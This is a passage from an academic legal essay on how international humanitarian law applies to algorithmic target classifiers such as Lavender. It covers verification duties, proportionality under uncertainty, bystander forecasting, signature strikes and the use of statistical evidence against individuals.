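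In August the ICRC called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a binding treaty. It also wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. The second limit would reduce errors much as Trumbull's limits do, by confining the weapons to targets that relatively few civilian objects resemble. In its working paper, the ICRC (2026) warns that weapons aimed at people would endanger wounded and surrendering fighters as well as civilians. A test that checked only whether each person belonged to the enemy's forces would count an attack on a surrendering soldier as a success.

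For now, any duty to measure a classifier's errors has to come from existing rules, because states did not agree to negotiate a treaty at the convention's review conference in November 2026. Midway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but the convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and that the conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open. The experts will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

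### Whether military cost can excuse any omission

The obvious objection to Wolf's test is that the army judges how burdensome its own precautions would be. It can nearly always say that analysts were busy, that the target might have escaped, or that delay would have endangered its troops. If the army can skip a precaution for such reasons, the precaution may protect civilians only when the army finds it convenient.

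Wolf answers that cost can excuse omitting a precaution only if the attack would still meet the minimum standards of distinction and proportionality without it. An army could not use a classifier that picked people almost at random and justify this by saying a better one was too expensive. This is right, but nobody has quantified the minimum standard for distinction, so it rules out only the worst methods.

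A commander who says that another check would have been too burdensome is making a factual claim. New Zealand's military manual, which Sari quotes, tells commanders to consider what reconnaissance and intelligence resources are available, how complete and reliable their information already is, and how much risk their forces would run to get more. An investigator with access to the records can check each of these. A commander's claim to have had no time is much less persuasive if the records show that the extra check would have taken ten hours per civilian spared and that the target had slept at the same address for a month.

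The army also creates some shortages itself. Ten analysts working 12-hour days can spend an hour on each of 120 names. If new software gives them 600 names a day, they have 12 minutes for each. The army could have hired more analysts or examined only the 120 most valuable targets, though it may call an hour per name infeasible. Sari cites the legal scholar Kimberley Trapp's argument that states must develop the information-gathering capabilities they need, in proportion to their resources. If that is correct, an army with the resources to build the classifier will struggle to argue that checking the results is beyond its means.

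The objection still has force where a precaution takes many resources and the threat is urgent. Commanders will disagree about such cases, and Wolf's test gives no way to settle them. The test is much stricter about precautions that take few resources, and measuring an error rate is usually one of these. Checking a random sample of 300 names for an hour each takes 300 hours, whether the list has 1,000 names or 37,000.

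### Whether armies can measure errors during a war

A second objection is that the error rate may be impossible to measure while the fighting continues. The enemy hides its members and people change their habits when the bombing starts, so last month's figure may no longer be accurate.

But a commander often needs only a rough figure. Suppose analysts investigate 50 names chosen at random and find that ten belong to civilians. The 95% confidence interval for the share of civilians on the list is very wide, from about 10% to 34%. On a list of 200 names, the one-hour check would take between six and 20 hours per civilian removed. If 20 hours is acceptable, she should order the check, and a more precise estimate would not change her decision.

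An army can also test its software on people it knows to be civilians, such as hospital staff or aid workers whose employers have given the army their names. If the software marks none of 3,000 such people, its false-positive rate for people like them is probably below 0.1%. But in a city with 970,000 civilians, even a rate of 0.1% could put 970 of them on the list. The rate may also differ for other civilians, who may resemble fighters more or less than aid workers do. Once troops have taken an area, the army can check names the software marked earlier against captured membership records and interviews with detainees.

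Changing conditions are a reason to measure error rates more often. Sari reads the duty to verify as continuing until the attack begins, and the British manual requires forces to keep reviewing target lists as new information arrives. Checking a small sample every week would show whether the error rate was rising.

The hardest case is when the analysts cannot tell whether the people in the sample are fighters. Suppose they spend a day on each of 50 names and still cannot decide about 20. They have no reliable error rate, but they have learned that, for roughly 40% of the list, a full day's work does not establish whether the person may be attacked. An officer with 20 seconds and the same information will not do better. Unless the army can find new evidence about those people, it has a problem with the rule on doubt in Article 50(1), whatever its error rate.

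## The view that the chance of a mistaken target counts in proportionality

Even an army that takes every feasible precaution will have some doubt about most of the people on its target list. On the third view, the commander includes that doubt in the proportionality assessment. If a man has a 10% chance of being a civilian, she adds a tenth of a civilian death to the bystander deaths she expects. She also counts only nine tenths of the advantage of killing a fighter.

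The view combines claims that different writers have defended separately, and some of them would reject the combination. Schmitt and Schauss discount the advantage by the chance that the identification is wrong, both in their formula for proportionality and in their test for identifying a target. They count the harm to a mistaken target only in the identification test, not as incidental harm. The philosopher Seth Lazar gives a moral reason to care about the risk of killing an innocent person, but he does not interpret the treaty. In *Killing in the Fog of War* (2012), Adil Haque describes a "Balancing Approach", under which the certainty a soldier needs depends on the balance of military and humanitarian considerations. Haque says leading states and scholars have embraced this approach, but he opposes it.

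### The case for counting it

Proportionality under Article 51(5)(b) depends on the loss of civilian life that an attack "may be expected to cause". Suppose a commander is about to bomb a man who has a 40% chance of being a civilian, and the blast has a 40% chance of killing his civilian neighbour. Killing either civilian would not help her win the war, so it would be odd if the law made her weigh the risk to the neighbour but let her ignore the equal risk of killing a civilian by hitting the man himself.

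The treaty also refers to the military advantage "anticipated", and a doubtful target offers less of it. Schmitt and Schauss give the example of an insurgent commander who may be in a particular building. He is much more likely to be there if live drone video shows him walking in than if an informant reported his presence several days ago. Even if he is inside, he may survive the strike, depending on which floor he is on and whether the building is wood or concrete. An attacker who counted the full value of his death would overstate the anticipated advantage, because she has only some chance of killing him.

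Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, argues that killing an innocent person is a worse wrong the more likely it was that the victim would be innocent. He imagines two versions of a case in which a demolition worker blows up a building and kills a man trapped inside. In the first, the building seems empty and the chance that someone is there is 1%. In the second, she hears a voice that might be a television, and the chance is 80%. By going ahead at 80%, she shows that she values avoiding his death at no more than 1.25 times the commercial gain from the demolition. At 1%, she might value it at up to 100 times the gain. Lazar adds that she makes the man's survival depend more on luck in the second version, which damages his security even apart from the death.

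Lazar applies the same principle when the killer knows someone will die but doubts whether that person is innocent. This kind of doubt remains when a classifier identifies a target. Under his principle, the expected number of deaths is not all that matters. Ten strikes with a 10% chance each of hitting a wrongly listed civilian would add one expected civilian death, as would two strikes with a 50% chance each. By Lazar's reasoning, killing a civilian in one of the 50% strikes would be a more serious wrong than killing one in a 10% strike.

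### Civilian deaths per fighter killed

Let p be the chance that the target is a lawful one, and b the number of bystanders the strike is likely to kill on average. If the bomb is certain to kill the target, the expected number of civilian deaths is b + 1 − p, and the expected number of fighters killed is p. Therefore

civilian deaths per fighter killed = (b + 1 − p) / p

| Expected bystander deaths | Target certainly a fighter | 90% likely | 60% likely | One-in-three chance |
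|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.4 | 5.7 | 11 |
| 15 | 15 | 16.8 | 25.7 | 47 |

If a strike would kill three bystanders, lowering the chance that the target is a fighter from 90% to 60% raises the expected civilian deaths per fighter killed from 3.4 to 5.7. Most of that increase comes from the smaller military advantage, because the same three bystanders die in a strike that is less likely to kill a fighter. Compared with a certain target, a 60% target adds 2.7 expected civilian deaths per fighter killed. Two of those are bystanders, and the other 0.7 comes from the chance that the target is a civilian.

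So Schmitt and Schauss's discount on the advantage accounts for three quarters of the effect in this case, even if proportionality never counts the mistaken target as civilian harm. If there are no bystanders, the discount accounts for none of the effect, because the target is then the only civilian who could die, and leaving him out makes the calculated civilian harm zero even when he is probably a civilian.

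Doubt about where the target is has much the same effect. Suppose a man is 90% likely to be a fighter but only 80% likely to be at home, and three relatives will die whether he is there or not. The chance of killing a fighter is 72%, and the expected number of civilian deaths per fighter killed is 4.3, up from 3.4 if he were certain to be at home.

None of these ratios is a legal limit, since one fighter may matter far more than another. But a commander who would hesitate to kill a particular fighter when five civilian deaths are expected should also hesitate when three are expected and the chance that the target is a fighter is 60%.

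### Why Corn and Sari put verification first

The opposing view is that proportionality applies only to attacks on lawful targets, so doubt about the target should be addressed at an earlier stage. Corn writes in *The Disproportionate Confusion About Proportionality* (2023) that if the attacker has not reasonably assessed the target as lawful, "launching the attack is unlawful and proportionality is not an issue". Sari concludes that operators of autonomous weapons cannot complete a proportionality assessment at launch unless they have already fully verified the target. He cites Corn's *War, Law, and the Oft Overlooked Value of Process* (2015), which treats precautions as the link between planning an operation and complying with the rule of distinction.

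The textual argument turns on the word "incidental". Sari's *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule* (2025) answers another scholar, Luigi Daniele, who had argued that civilian harm is incidental only if it is the lesser effect of an attack. Sari defines it instead as "the fortuitous and undesired consequence of an attack directed against a military objective". He describes four ways in which such harm can occur:

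- A missile hits an armoured vehicle and sets off a second explosion that kills someone nearby.
- A civilian is riding in a military vehicle when a helicopter fires on it.
- A tank shell aimed at a dugout also kills people within its blast.
- An artillery crew adjusting its aim at a military target lands some shells on civilians.

In each case, the attacker is aiming at a real military objective, and the civilian is someone other than the target. A shopkeeper whom an army has mistaken for a fighter does not fit this description, because he is the target. Israel's Supreme Court used similar language in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings, saying that proportionality arises when an operation is directed at combatants "yet civilians are also harmed".

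A defender of the third view can answer that Sari himself judges attacks by what the attacker intends, not by their outcome. If so, a commander who reasonably takes the shopkeeper for a fighter is directing her attack at a fighter, and the shopkeeper's death is fortuitous and undesired. Sari partly agrees, saying that an attack on a misidentified civilian is not indiscriminate, at least where the attacker took all feasible measures to verify the target. But the treaty's word "incidental" more naturally describes harm to people other than the target, so Corn and Sari have the better reading on whether harm to the target counts as incidental.

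Their reading does not account for the doubt that remains after verification. Corn requires a reasonable assessment, but a reasonable assessment can still have a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. If the commander then treats the target as certain, she overestimates the advantage. Suppose the law let her attack only people who were at least 85% likely to be fighters. If she treated a man at 86% as certainly a fighter, and the attack would also kill three bystanders, she would record three civilian deaths per fighter when the expected ratio was 3.7. Discounting the advantage avoids that error without classing the target as a bystander, so it is compatible with verifying first.

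### How likely harm must be before it counts

Discounting harm by its probability is controversial even when the people at risk are ordinary bystanders. States drafting the treaty chose "expected to cause" over "create a risk of", although the official who reported on the negotiations could not explain the difference. Schmitt and Schauss think the chosen words require more certainty. If they are right, a small chance of killing a civilian might not count at all.

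Schmitt and Schauss compare two unofficial manuals, drafted by experts, that differ on how the likelihood of civilian harm should count. Most of the experts on the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, which covers cyber operations, held that an attacker must count harm in full if she reasonably expects it and ignore it if it is speculative. A minority thought that less likely harm needs less military advantage to justify it. A Harvard manual on air and missile warfare reads "expected" as more likely than not. Schmitt and Schauss side with the Tallinn minority. They argue that counting unlikely harm in full would restrict attacks too much, while ignoring it would disregard a real danger to civilians.

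Their position is the most sensible of these. If five neighbours each have an independent 40% chance of dying, none is more likely than not to die, yet the chance that at least one dies is 92%. A commander who applied the Harvard test to each neighbour separately would expect no deaths, although the average number of deaths would be two. She could avoid this error by asking how many deaths are more likely than not in total, which also gives two. But a single doubtful target has no larger total to be counted in, so a 40% chance of killing a civilian would count as zero.

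German prosecutors interpreted expected harm narrowly in the case of Colonel Georg Klein, who ordered a 2009 air strike that killed civilians near Kunduz, Afghanistan. They decided in 2010 that proportionality did not apply because Klein had expected no incidental civilian harm. Sari cites the decision and says that the European Court of Human Rights confirmed the point in 2021. Under the third view, a commander who believed that everyone at a site was a fighter would still have to assess proportionality. If the evidence left a 10% chance that all 50 people there were civilians, the commander would have to count five expected civilian deaths, although the strike would actually kill either no civilians or 50.

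### Why the sum cannot be the only test

Whatever one thinks of the dispute over "incidental", a commander cannot simply add up expected harm and approve every strike whose advantage is large enough. Suppose she values killing a fighter as highly as sparing w civilians, and attacks whenever the expected gain at least equals the expected harm. The lowest chance of being a fighter that she would accept is

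p = (b + 1) / (w + 1)

If a commander judges a fighter's death to be worth five civilian lives and expects one bystander to die, then on this view she can attack a man with a one-in-three chance of being a fighter, even though he is probably a civilian. The chance must be at least one in six if there are no bystanders, and five in six if she expects four to die. The required certainty is therefore lowest for a man who is alone, although being alone is no evidence that he is a fighter.

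Officers reported that Israel's army accepted 15 bystander deaths for one junior fighter. An army that does this must value the fighter's death at 15 civilian lives or more. At that value, weighing expected military gain against expected civilian harm would permit an attack on a lone man with a one-in-16 chance of being a fighter. Because the treaty prohibits only "excessive" harm, a proportionality test could permit attacks at even lower odds.

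Schmitt and Schauss's test for identifying the target would also allow an attack on the man with a one-in-three chance of being a lawful target, because it is also a sum. The test forbids acting on speculation, but that would hardly exclude him if real evidence had raised the chance from one in 300.

One remedy is to count killing a mistaken target as worse than killing a bystander. Lazar's *In dubious battle* (2018) favours this kind of approach. He argues that a fixed standard of certainty for killing, like the criminal courts' "beyond a reasonable doubt", faces insurmountable obstacles, and that building moral constraints into decision theory is more promising. If the commander in the example gave a mistaken target ten times the weight of a bystander, she would need a 73% chance that the man was a fighter. But if she valued the fighter's death at 50 civilian lives instead of five, 18%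 would be enough. No fixed weight can rule out attacks on probable civilians, because a valuable enough target will always outweigh it.

Haque would instead require at least a reasonable belief that the person is a combatant, however great the military advantage. In a seminar talk recorded as Haque and Al-Hakim (2012), he criticises the Balancing Approach for ignoring the moral differences between killing civilians intentionally and unintentionally, and between killing and letting die. By Schmitt and Schauss's account, a belief is reasonable only if the evidence that the person is a lawful target clearly outweighs the evidence that he is not, and is reliable enough to justify forming any belief. A score based only on a few weeks of phone records might meet the first requirement but not the second.

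Above that minimum, the certainty Haque requires depends on the threat. If a soldier sees three armed men who are not currently threatening anyone, he needs Haque's highest level of certainty that they are insurgents. If they seem about to attack a similar number of soldiers or civilians, a middle level is enough. The minimum is enough only if they seem about to attack a substantially larger number.

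*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) replies that relying on a soldier's beliefs causes conceptual and practical problems, and would set the minimum at a preponderance of the evidence. It also argues that once the evidence passes this minimum, giving more weight to the difference between killing and letting die would count that difference twice. A preponderance standard would rule out attacking the man with a one-in-three chance of being a fighter, but not a man with a 51% chance. An army that attacked many people at 51% would kill almost one misidentified civilian for every fighter, in addition to any bystanders.

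The law already has room for a minimum probability that the target is lawful, in the duty to verify and the rule on doubt. A commander who respected such a minimum and then discounted the military advantage for the remaining doubt would avoid the worst results of either approach alone. The minimum would stop her from attacking a probable civilian, however important the target might be, and the discount would stop her from treating a 51% chance as certainty when she weighed the lives of his neighbours.

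### How armies estimate bystander deaths

An error in the bystander estimate can matter more than an error about the target. With three expected bystanders and a 90% chance that the target is a fighter, the expected ratio is 3.4 civilian deaths per fighter killed. If the estimate misses one bystander, the true ratio is 4.6. An error about the target would raise the ratio that much only if the real chance that the target is a fighter were 72%.

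The 2012 edition of the US military's collateral damage methodology, which the government released to the American Civil Liberties Union, considers the weapon, the distance from the blast, population density and the strength of buildings. The result determines how senior an officer must approve the strike. Schmitt and Schauss point out that the methodology is not strictly a tool for assessing proportionality, although its inputs affect how likely civilians are to die. The current edition was restricted when they wrote in 2019, which made it hard for outsiders to judge how accurate the forecasts were.

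Some armies also use a non-combatant casualty cutoff value. If the forecast is below it, an officer may be able to approve the strike without asking a superior. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) warns that such numbers can replace the case-by-case judgment the law requires, and that decision-support systems will make this worse by producing more of them, faster. She also fears anchoring, in which a commander stays close to an early forecast even when new information suggests a different answer. She concludes that proportionality cannot be reduced to arithmetic.

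She is right that no sum can determine what is excessive. A cutoff based only on forecast bystander deaths also leaves out the chance that the target is a civilian. Under a cutoff of zero, an officer could approve a strike on a man alone in a car who has an even chance of being a civilian, and the file would record no expected civilian deaths when the expected number was half a death. Sending every doubtful target to a senior officer, whatever the bystander forecast, would fix this omission.

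Armies also have to decide whom to count as a bystander. Suppose a targeted man is in a house with six unidentified men, each of whom has a 50% chance of being one of his fighters. Weighting them by probability gives three civilians, but Article 50(1) requires the commander to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, which gives six. The rule on doubt should prevail here. Otherwise, a classifier that gave everyone near a target a modest score could lower the bystander count without establishing that any of them was a fighter.

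### Israel's evacuation monitor

In October 2023 Israel ordered more than a million people in northern Gaza to move south and tracked their phones, reportedly over a million of them, to see how many had left. According to Human Rights Watch, journalists at the army's southern headquarters in Beer Sheva saw large screens showing a map of Gaza divided into 620 blocks, coloured by how far each had emptied. Officers told the journalists that this information helped determine what forces could do in each area and which weapons they could use.

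Human Rights Watch warns that commanders relying on this system could wrongly conclude that an area held few civilians. Locating a phone from the masts it can reach is imprecise, and the fighting had damaged many masts. Israel had also cut the power lines, so people who stayed often could not charge their phones. Gaza had 1,041,198 active mobile subscriptions before the war, about one for every 2.2 residents, so a single phone could represent a whole family.

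In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data that the army had apparently published by mistake in the source code of its public evacuation website. The data listed the population, civilian movements and number of attacks for each of the 620 blocks. The population figures matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch believes the data came from systems for monitoring the evacuation and projecting civilian harm, but could not confirm how the army used it. Planners may have corrected the old figures elsewhere.

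Errors can multiply when a monitor estimates how many civilians remain in an area from census figures and phone activity. Suppose a block had 3,000 residents in the census and 3,900 when the war began. A third of them, 1,300 people, stay, but half of their phones have no power. The monitor detects one sixth of the phones it used to, applies that share to the census figure and reports 500 people. For any house in the block, a forecast based on that report would be too low by a factor of 2.6, so an expected two bystanders would really be about five. The army could correct for dead batteries by comparing the block with places where it knew how many people were present, but only if phones there were going dead at a similar rate.

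A correct figure for the block could still mislead a commander about a particular house. The blocks averaged about 3,700 residents each. If 370 remained in a block with 100 buildings, the average would be fewer than four people per building, but they might all be sheltering in five buildings, with 74 people in each. The army also doesn't choose buildings at random. When it strikes because of an alert that a man has just come home, the alert is evidence that his household did not evacuate, so his relatives are more likely to be inside than the block's average suggests. In areas that people fled to, other families may have moved in as well.

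### Using a range instead of one number

A single forecast leaves out this uncertainty. Suppose software predicts that a strike on a house would kill two bystanders because that is the most likely number, but there is a one-in-five chance that displaced relatives have moved in and 12 would die. The average number of bystander deaths is four. If the target is 90% likely to be a fighter, a commander who uses the most likely number will calculate 2.3 expected civilian deaths per expected fighter killed, including the chance that the target is a civilian, instead of 4.6.

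The average of four deaths also matches neither possible outcome, and it doesn't show her that one such strike in five would kill 12 people. She might consider two deaths acceptable for this target and 12 clearly excessive. On the Tallinn majority's reading, she would have to decide whether a one-in-five chance is a reasonable expectation, and so count either all 12 deaths or only two. Schmitt and Schauss's approach at least counts the larger number in proportion to its likelihood.

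A wide range is often a reason to look again before attacking. If an hour of drone video would show whether two people or 12 were living in the house, she could strike in the first case and hold off in the second. Article 57 requires her to check if feasible, and a forecast of "two" would have given her no reason to look. Seeing both possibilities might also make her less likely to anchor on the lower one.

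Errors about the target and about the bystanders can occur together, and a range should allow for that. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a fighter is at home with three relatives, and a 10% chance that his phone has passed to a civilian cousin in a shelter with 20 other people. In the second case, the forecast of three bystanders is for the wrong building. Allowing for this raises the expected toll from 3.4 civilian deaths per fighter to 5.3, even though the chance of a mistaken target is still 10%.

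An army can test its bystander forecasts without carrying out a strike. It can pick 100 houses at random from those it might strike, record how many people the software predicts in each, and have drone crews count the people who go in and out over a day. If the software predicts 300 people in total and the crews count 600, it misses at least half of the people who would be at risk.

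## The view that group statistics cannot make an individual a lawful target

The three views so far all give the error rate some part in the decision to attack. Critics who hold the fourth view deny that it can ever establish whether a particular person is a lawful target. A score of 90 describes people who call, travel and change phones in a certain way. The critics argue that the law requires a judgment about the individual, which cannot be made from facts about other people.

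Suppose two men on the commander's list have identical phone records, so the classifier assigns them the same score. One keeps moving between houses because he stores rockets in them, the other because he repairs refrigerators. If nine in ten people with such records are fighters, that figure applies equally to both men, and she cannot use it to tell them apart.

The treaty gives these critics some support. Under Article 51(3), a civilian loses protection only while he himself takes part in the fighting. Under Article 50(3), a population remains civilian even if there are fighters among it, so living among fighters does not make someone a lawful target. Sari's view that the duty to verify applies to the actual target also supports the critics.

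### Whether scores reverse the presumption of civilian status

Human Rights Watch objects that suspicion scores reverse the law's presumption that people are civilians. It compares Lavender to predictive policing, in which the police process data on people nobody suspects of a crime and so, in its view, presume the general population guilty. Scoring everyone in a war likewise creates presumptions about who may be attacked. Human Rights Watch adds that the scoring criteria come from an algorithm, not from IHL, and that nobody can properly examine them.

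Scoring people does not by itself reverse the presumption of civilian status. In the hypothetical city with 30,000 fighters, the classifier leaves 96% of adults off the list. Reviewers can reverse the presumption afterwards, when they decide what to do about a listed person they know little about.

Suppose 20 of the commander's 200 names belong to civilians. Reviewers find clear evidence that 110 of the people are fighters and ten are civilians, but learn nothing useful about the other 80. If they remove only the ten, 190 names remain and about 5% are wrong. If they keep only the 110, no wrong names remain, but they lose 70 real fighters. The first rule makes each of the 80 a target until somebody shows that he is a civilian, which is what Human Rights Watch fears. One in eight of those 80 people is a civilian, a much higher share than the 5% for the whole list. According to the officers,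 the army applied a rule like this to Lavender's lists, keeping each name unless the person turned out to be a woman.

### Two courts on judging people one at a time

Israel's Supreme Court came close to the fourth view in *Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel*, its 2006 judgment on targeted killings. The government had asked the judges to recognise a category of "unlawful combatants", whom it could attack because they took a continuous part in the conflict. The judges declined and treated members of armed groups as civilians who lose protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under that rule, an attacker needs to know what a person does.

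The judges counted carrying weapons to the place of use, driving ammunition there, and planning or ordering attacks as direct participation, but not selling food or medicine to fighters or giving general support. A driver and a grocer may phone the same militants equally often, so a classifier that relies on contacts could easily confuse them. The judges also held that someone who fought once and then broke away regains protection, while someone who has made an armed group his "home" and commits one attack after another does not regain it by resting in between. A man who left the group last year may still have the same friends, so the classifier may still give him the same score.

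The court required thoroughly verified information and put a heavy burden of proof on the army. Quoting the ICRC's customary law study, it wrote that "one cannot automatically attack anyone who might appear dubious". It also required an independent investigation after each attack into whether the army had identified the target correctly. If every attack were investigated, the army would learn its error rate as well as the facts of each case.

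Even so, *On Target?*, a comment on the judgment, criticises the court for defining direct participation too broadly and disregarding the concept's "important evidentiary function". Anyone can see what a man firing a rifle is doing. If an army may also attack him at home because of his role, it has to infer that role from informants or data, and is more likely to be wrong.

The judgment does not mention statistics, and a score could count as verified information if someone had verified what it meant. The case also concerned strikes on individually selected suspects, whom Israel could sometimes arrest instead, so the judges did not have to say how an army should handle tens of thousands of names.

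In 2009 the Yugoslavia tribunal rejected a cruder use of group reasoning. Dragomir Milošević, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo after Galić, argued on appeal that parts of the city held so many military objectives that they were military zones. In the ruling, available in the case-law database of the International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals, the appeal judges held that attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants "on a case-by-case basis". They were not persuaded by his argument about the proportion of civilians in such areas, and said that a general claim to have attacked military zones was "bound to fail".

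An attacker who relies only on the average for a group of people with similar scores does not look at its members individually, and in that respect the group resembles a zone. But a zone groups people by location, so it can include both a baker and a rocket crew who live on the same street, while a score at least uses each person's own records. The ruling clearly forbids bombing a district because 90% of the men in it are fighters, but it does not address what kind of evidence a case-by-case judgment may use.

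### Which signatures can justify a drone strike

The United States was attacking people on the basis of observed traits long before Lavender. *One Hell of a Killing Machine* (Heller, 2013) examines its "signature strikes", drone attacks on men whose names it did not know but who showed characteristics it associated with terrorism, unlike "personality strikes", which target known individuals. According to the UCLA International Institute (2013), which reported a lecture Heller gave on the article, he asks of each strike whether the signature, if present, would make the person a lawful target, and whether there was enough evidence that the person showed it. A strike is lawful only if the answer to both questions is yes. Heller applied them to several of the 14 or more signatures that the US reportedly used.

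| Signature | Heller's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Transporting weapons | Lawful, though merely being armed is not enough, since nearly all men in Yemen are |
| Being in a known al-Qaeda compound | Lawful, but only during military use if the compound is mainly civilian |
| Being a man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity | Never lawful |
| Consorting with known militants | Never lawful |
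| Travelling with other armed men in a truck in an area al-Qaeda controls | Never lawful |
| "Facilitating" terrorism | Depends on the act: guiding an armed group counts, but recruiting for it, financing it or feeding its members does not |

The institute reports that Heller rejected the middle three for lack of evidence. They also seem to fail his first question, because even conclusive proof that someone is a 25-year-old man in a dangerous district would not make him a lawful target.

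One of the traits in the Unit 8200 commander's book is being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant. This is a digital form of consorting, so it would fail as a signature. But Heller's approach does not rule out using such a trait as evidence. An army could argue that the signature is membership of an armed group's fighting wing, and that contacts and phone habits help to prove it. Heller said that confirming membership requires following a person over time with intercepted communications and human sources. Armies rarely use those resources on junior militants, who were the main victims of signature strikes and made up most of Lavender's list.

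Little public evidence shows how often the signatures were wrong. In Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012), Heller cites a Reuters report that only 8% of 500 "militants" killed by drones between 2008 and 2010 were senior enough for the US to have known who they were. He also quotes an official who said in 2011 that signature strikes had killed twice as many "wanted terrorists" as personality strikes. Whether that indicates success depends on how many strikes of each kind there were. If signature strikes were ten times as common, each killed, on average, a fifth as many wanted terrorists as a personality strike did.

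The US government's own count of civilian deaths could not have shown how accurate the signatures were. Opinio Juris' *Signature Strikes* (2012) quotes a New York Times report that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants. If a strike killed three fighters and two farmers, all men of military age, the government would have recorded no civilian deaths. An error rate calculated from such records would be close to zero however bad the signatures were.

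### The gatecrasher puzzle

Philosophers and lawyers have long debated a similar problem with evidence in court. A thousand people attend a concert, but the organiser sold only 100 tickets, so 90% of the crowd did not pay. The organiser picks one man from the crowd and sues him for the price of a ticket. Nobody saw how he got in or kept the tickets. A civil court normally needs only to find it more likely than not that he did not pay, and there is a 90% chance that he didn't. Yet most people think he should win, and courts hesitate to find anyone liable on statistics alone. If an usher testified that she had seen him climb the fence, the court would probably believe her, even if such witnesses were right only nine times in ten.

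L. Jonathan Cohen, a British philosopher, introduced the puzzle in 1977 with a hypothetical crowd in which 501 of 1,000 people had not paid for admission. The highest court of Massachusetts had faced a version of it in 1945, when a driver sued a bus company after a bus forced her off the road at night. Her main evidence was that no other company was licensed to run that route. The judges accepted that the odds somewhat favoured her but held that this was not enough, and they rejected her claim.

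A classifier's output is better evidence than the concert statistic. Everyone in the crowd attended the concert, so attendance doesn't help distinguish those who paid from those who didn't. In the hypothetical city, being listed is 90 times as common among fighters as among civilians. But being listed doesn't distinguish the fighters on the list from the civilians on it. A reviewer who knows only that a person is listed, and that 10% of the people listed are there by mistake, therefore has the same sort of evidence as the concert organiser. If she also examines that person's calls, movements and work, she has more evidence.

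### Do the explanations apply in war?

Some writers explain courts' reluctance to rely on statistics alone by pointing to the missing evidence. An organiser who brings only a statistic may not have looked for camera footage, and accepting the statistic would encourage him not to look. This reason is at least as strong in war, where commanders have a duty to verify targets. But it only shows that a commander should not rely on the score alone while she can feasibly get better evidence. It gives her no reason to disregard the score after she has looked everywhere she feasibly can.

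Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher, argued in 1986 that evidence about an individual must have a suitable causal connection with the fact in dispute. The man's climbing the fence would have caused the usher's testimony, but nothing he in particular did explains why 90% of the crowd got in free. On this account, some of a classifier's features are much better evidence than others. Being a fighter may cause a man to change phones to avoid surveillance. If he is in a chat group because his neighbour is a militant, his membership may reflect only where he lives. The army would need to know which cause was at work, and it cannot learn this from a single score.

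David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher offered a different explanation in 2012, based on incentives. If the man had bought a ticket, the usher would probably not have testified against him, but the 90% figure would have been the same. If courts relied on such figures, nobody in the crowd would have a reason to pay. Incentives matter in war too, because civilians who keep out of the fighting ought to be safer for it. An army that attacked every man in a district where most men were fighters would remove the civilians' incentive to keep out of the fighting.

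In the hypothetical city, staying out of the fighting mostly keeps people off the classifier's list, since a civilian's chance of being listed is 1% and a fighter's is 90%. But for some civilians it makes no difference. SKYNET gave a high score to a journalist whose work took him to the places militants go, and he could have lowered his score only by giving up that work. Civilians also cannot avoid suspicious habits if the army keeps its list of those habits secret.

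Martin Smith, a philosopher at Edinburgh, asks whether we would need an explanation if the evidence turned out to be misleading. If the man at the concert had paid, we would need none, because 100 people did. If the usher was wrong, there must be a reason, such as poor light or a lie. When an army strikes a shopkeeper who was wrongly listed, the error needs no explanation if the army already expected one name in ten to be wrong. This is much of what is disturbing about the reported approval of Lavender.

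As a rule for war, however, Smith's account would be dangerous. It would bar an army from relying on even a very accurate score but let it rely on a witness who is often mistaken. Suppose a calibrated score is right about 99% of the people above a certain threshold, and an army's informants are right about 80% of the people they name. In 200 strikes, the army would attack two civilians if it relied on the score and 40 if it relied on the informants. Choosing the informants would therefore kill 38 more civilians, whereas the organiser usually loses the price of a ticket when a court rejects a statistic.

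Explanations based on blame hardly apply here, because an attack on a soldier is not a punishment. These include the view of some philosophers that it is disrespectful to hold a person responsible for what people like him usually do. A conscript who has never fired a shot is a lawful target because he belongs to the army. Since the law already allows attacks based on group membership, the objection to group statistics has to concern how the attacker proves membership.

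### The uniform as a proxy

Defenders of classifiers reply that every identification in war is probabilistic. Wolf points out that even a uniform is only a proxy for combatant status. It works well in wars where every side puts its own combatants, and nobody else, in uniform. The chance that someone in uniform is a civilian is then so small that an attacker can practically ignore it.

A uniform also has advantages that a phone profile would lack even if it predicted combatant status more accurately. Armies choose uniforms to make their members recognisable, and the law generally requires combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians when they attack. Civilians know what a uniform looks like and can avoid wearing one, but they do not know which phone habits an enemy's software treats as suspicious. The comparison with uniforms therefore shows that an attacker may sometimes use a proxy,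 but not that every proxy is equally acceptable.

Wolf's second reply is that traits that are weak evidence individually can be strong evidence together. Suppose a classifier uses ten traits, each twice as common among fighters as among civilians. In the city with 30,000 fighters, having one trait raises a person's chance of being a fighter from 3% to about 6%. If the traits occur independently within each group, a fighter is 1,024 times as likely as a civilian to have all ten, and a person who has all ten has a 97% chance of being a fighter.

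This result assumes that the ten traits are independent. If they reflect only three habits, they may make fighters only eight times as likely as civilians to match, and the chance that someone who matches is a fighter is 20%. War can link traits in this way. Human Rights Watch notes that people in conflict zones may suddenly change phones or numbers. A family that has fled a bombing is also likely to change its address, call relatives at odd hours and join new chat groups. A classifier trained in peacetime would treat these changes as separate signs of militancy, even though they all have the same cause.

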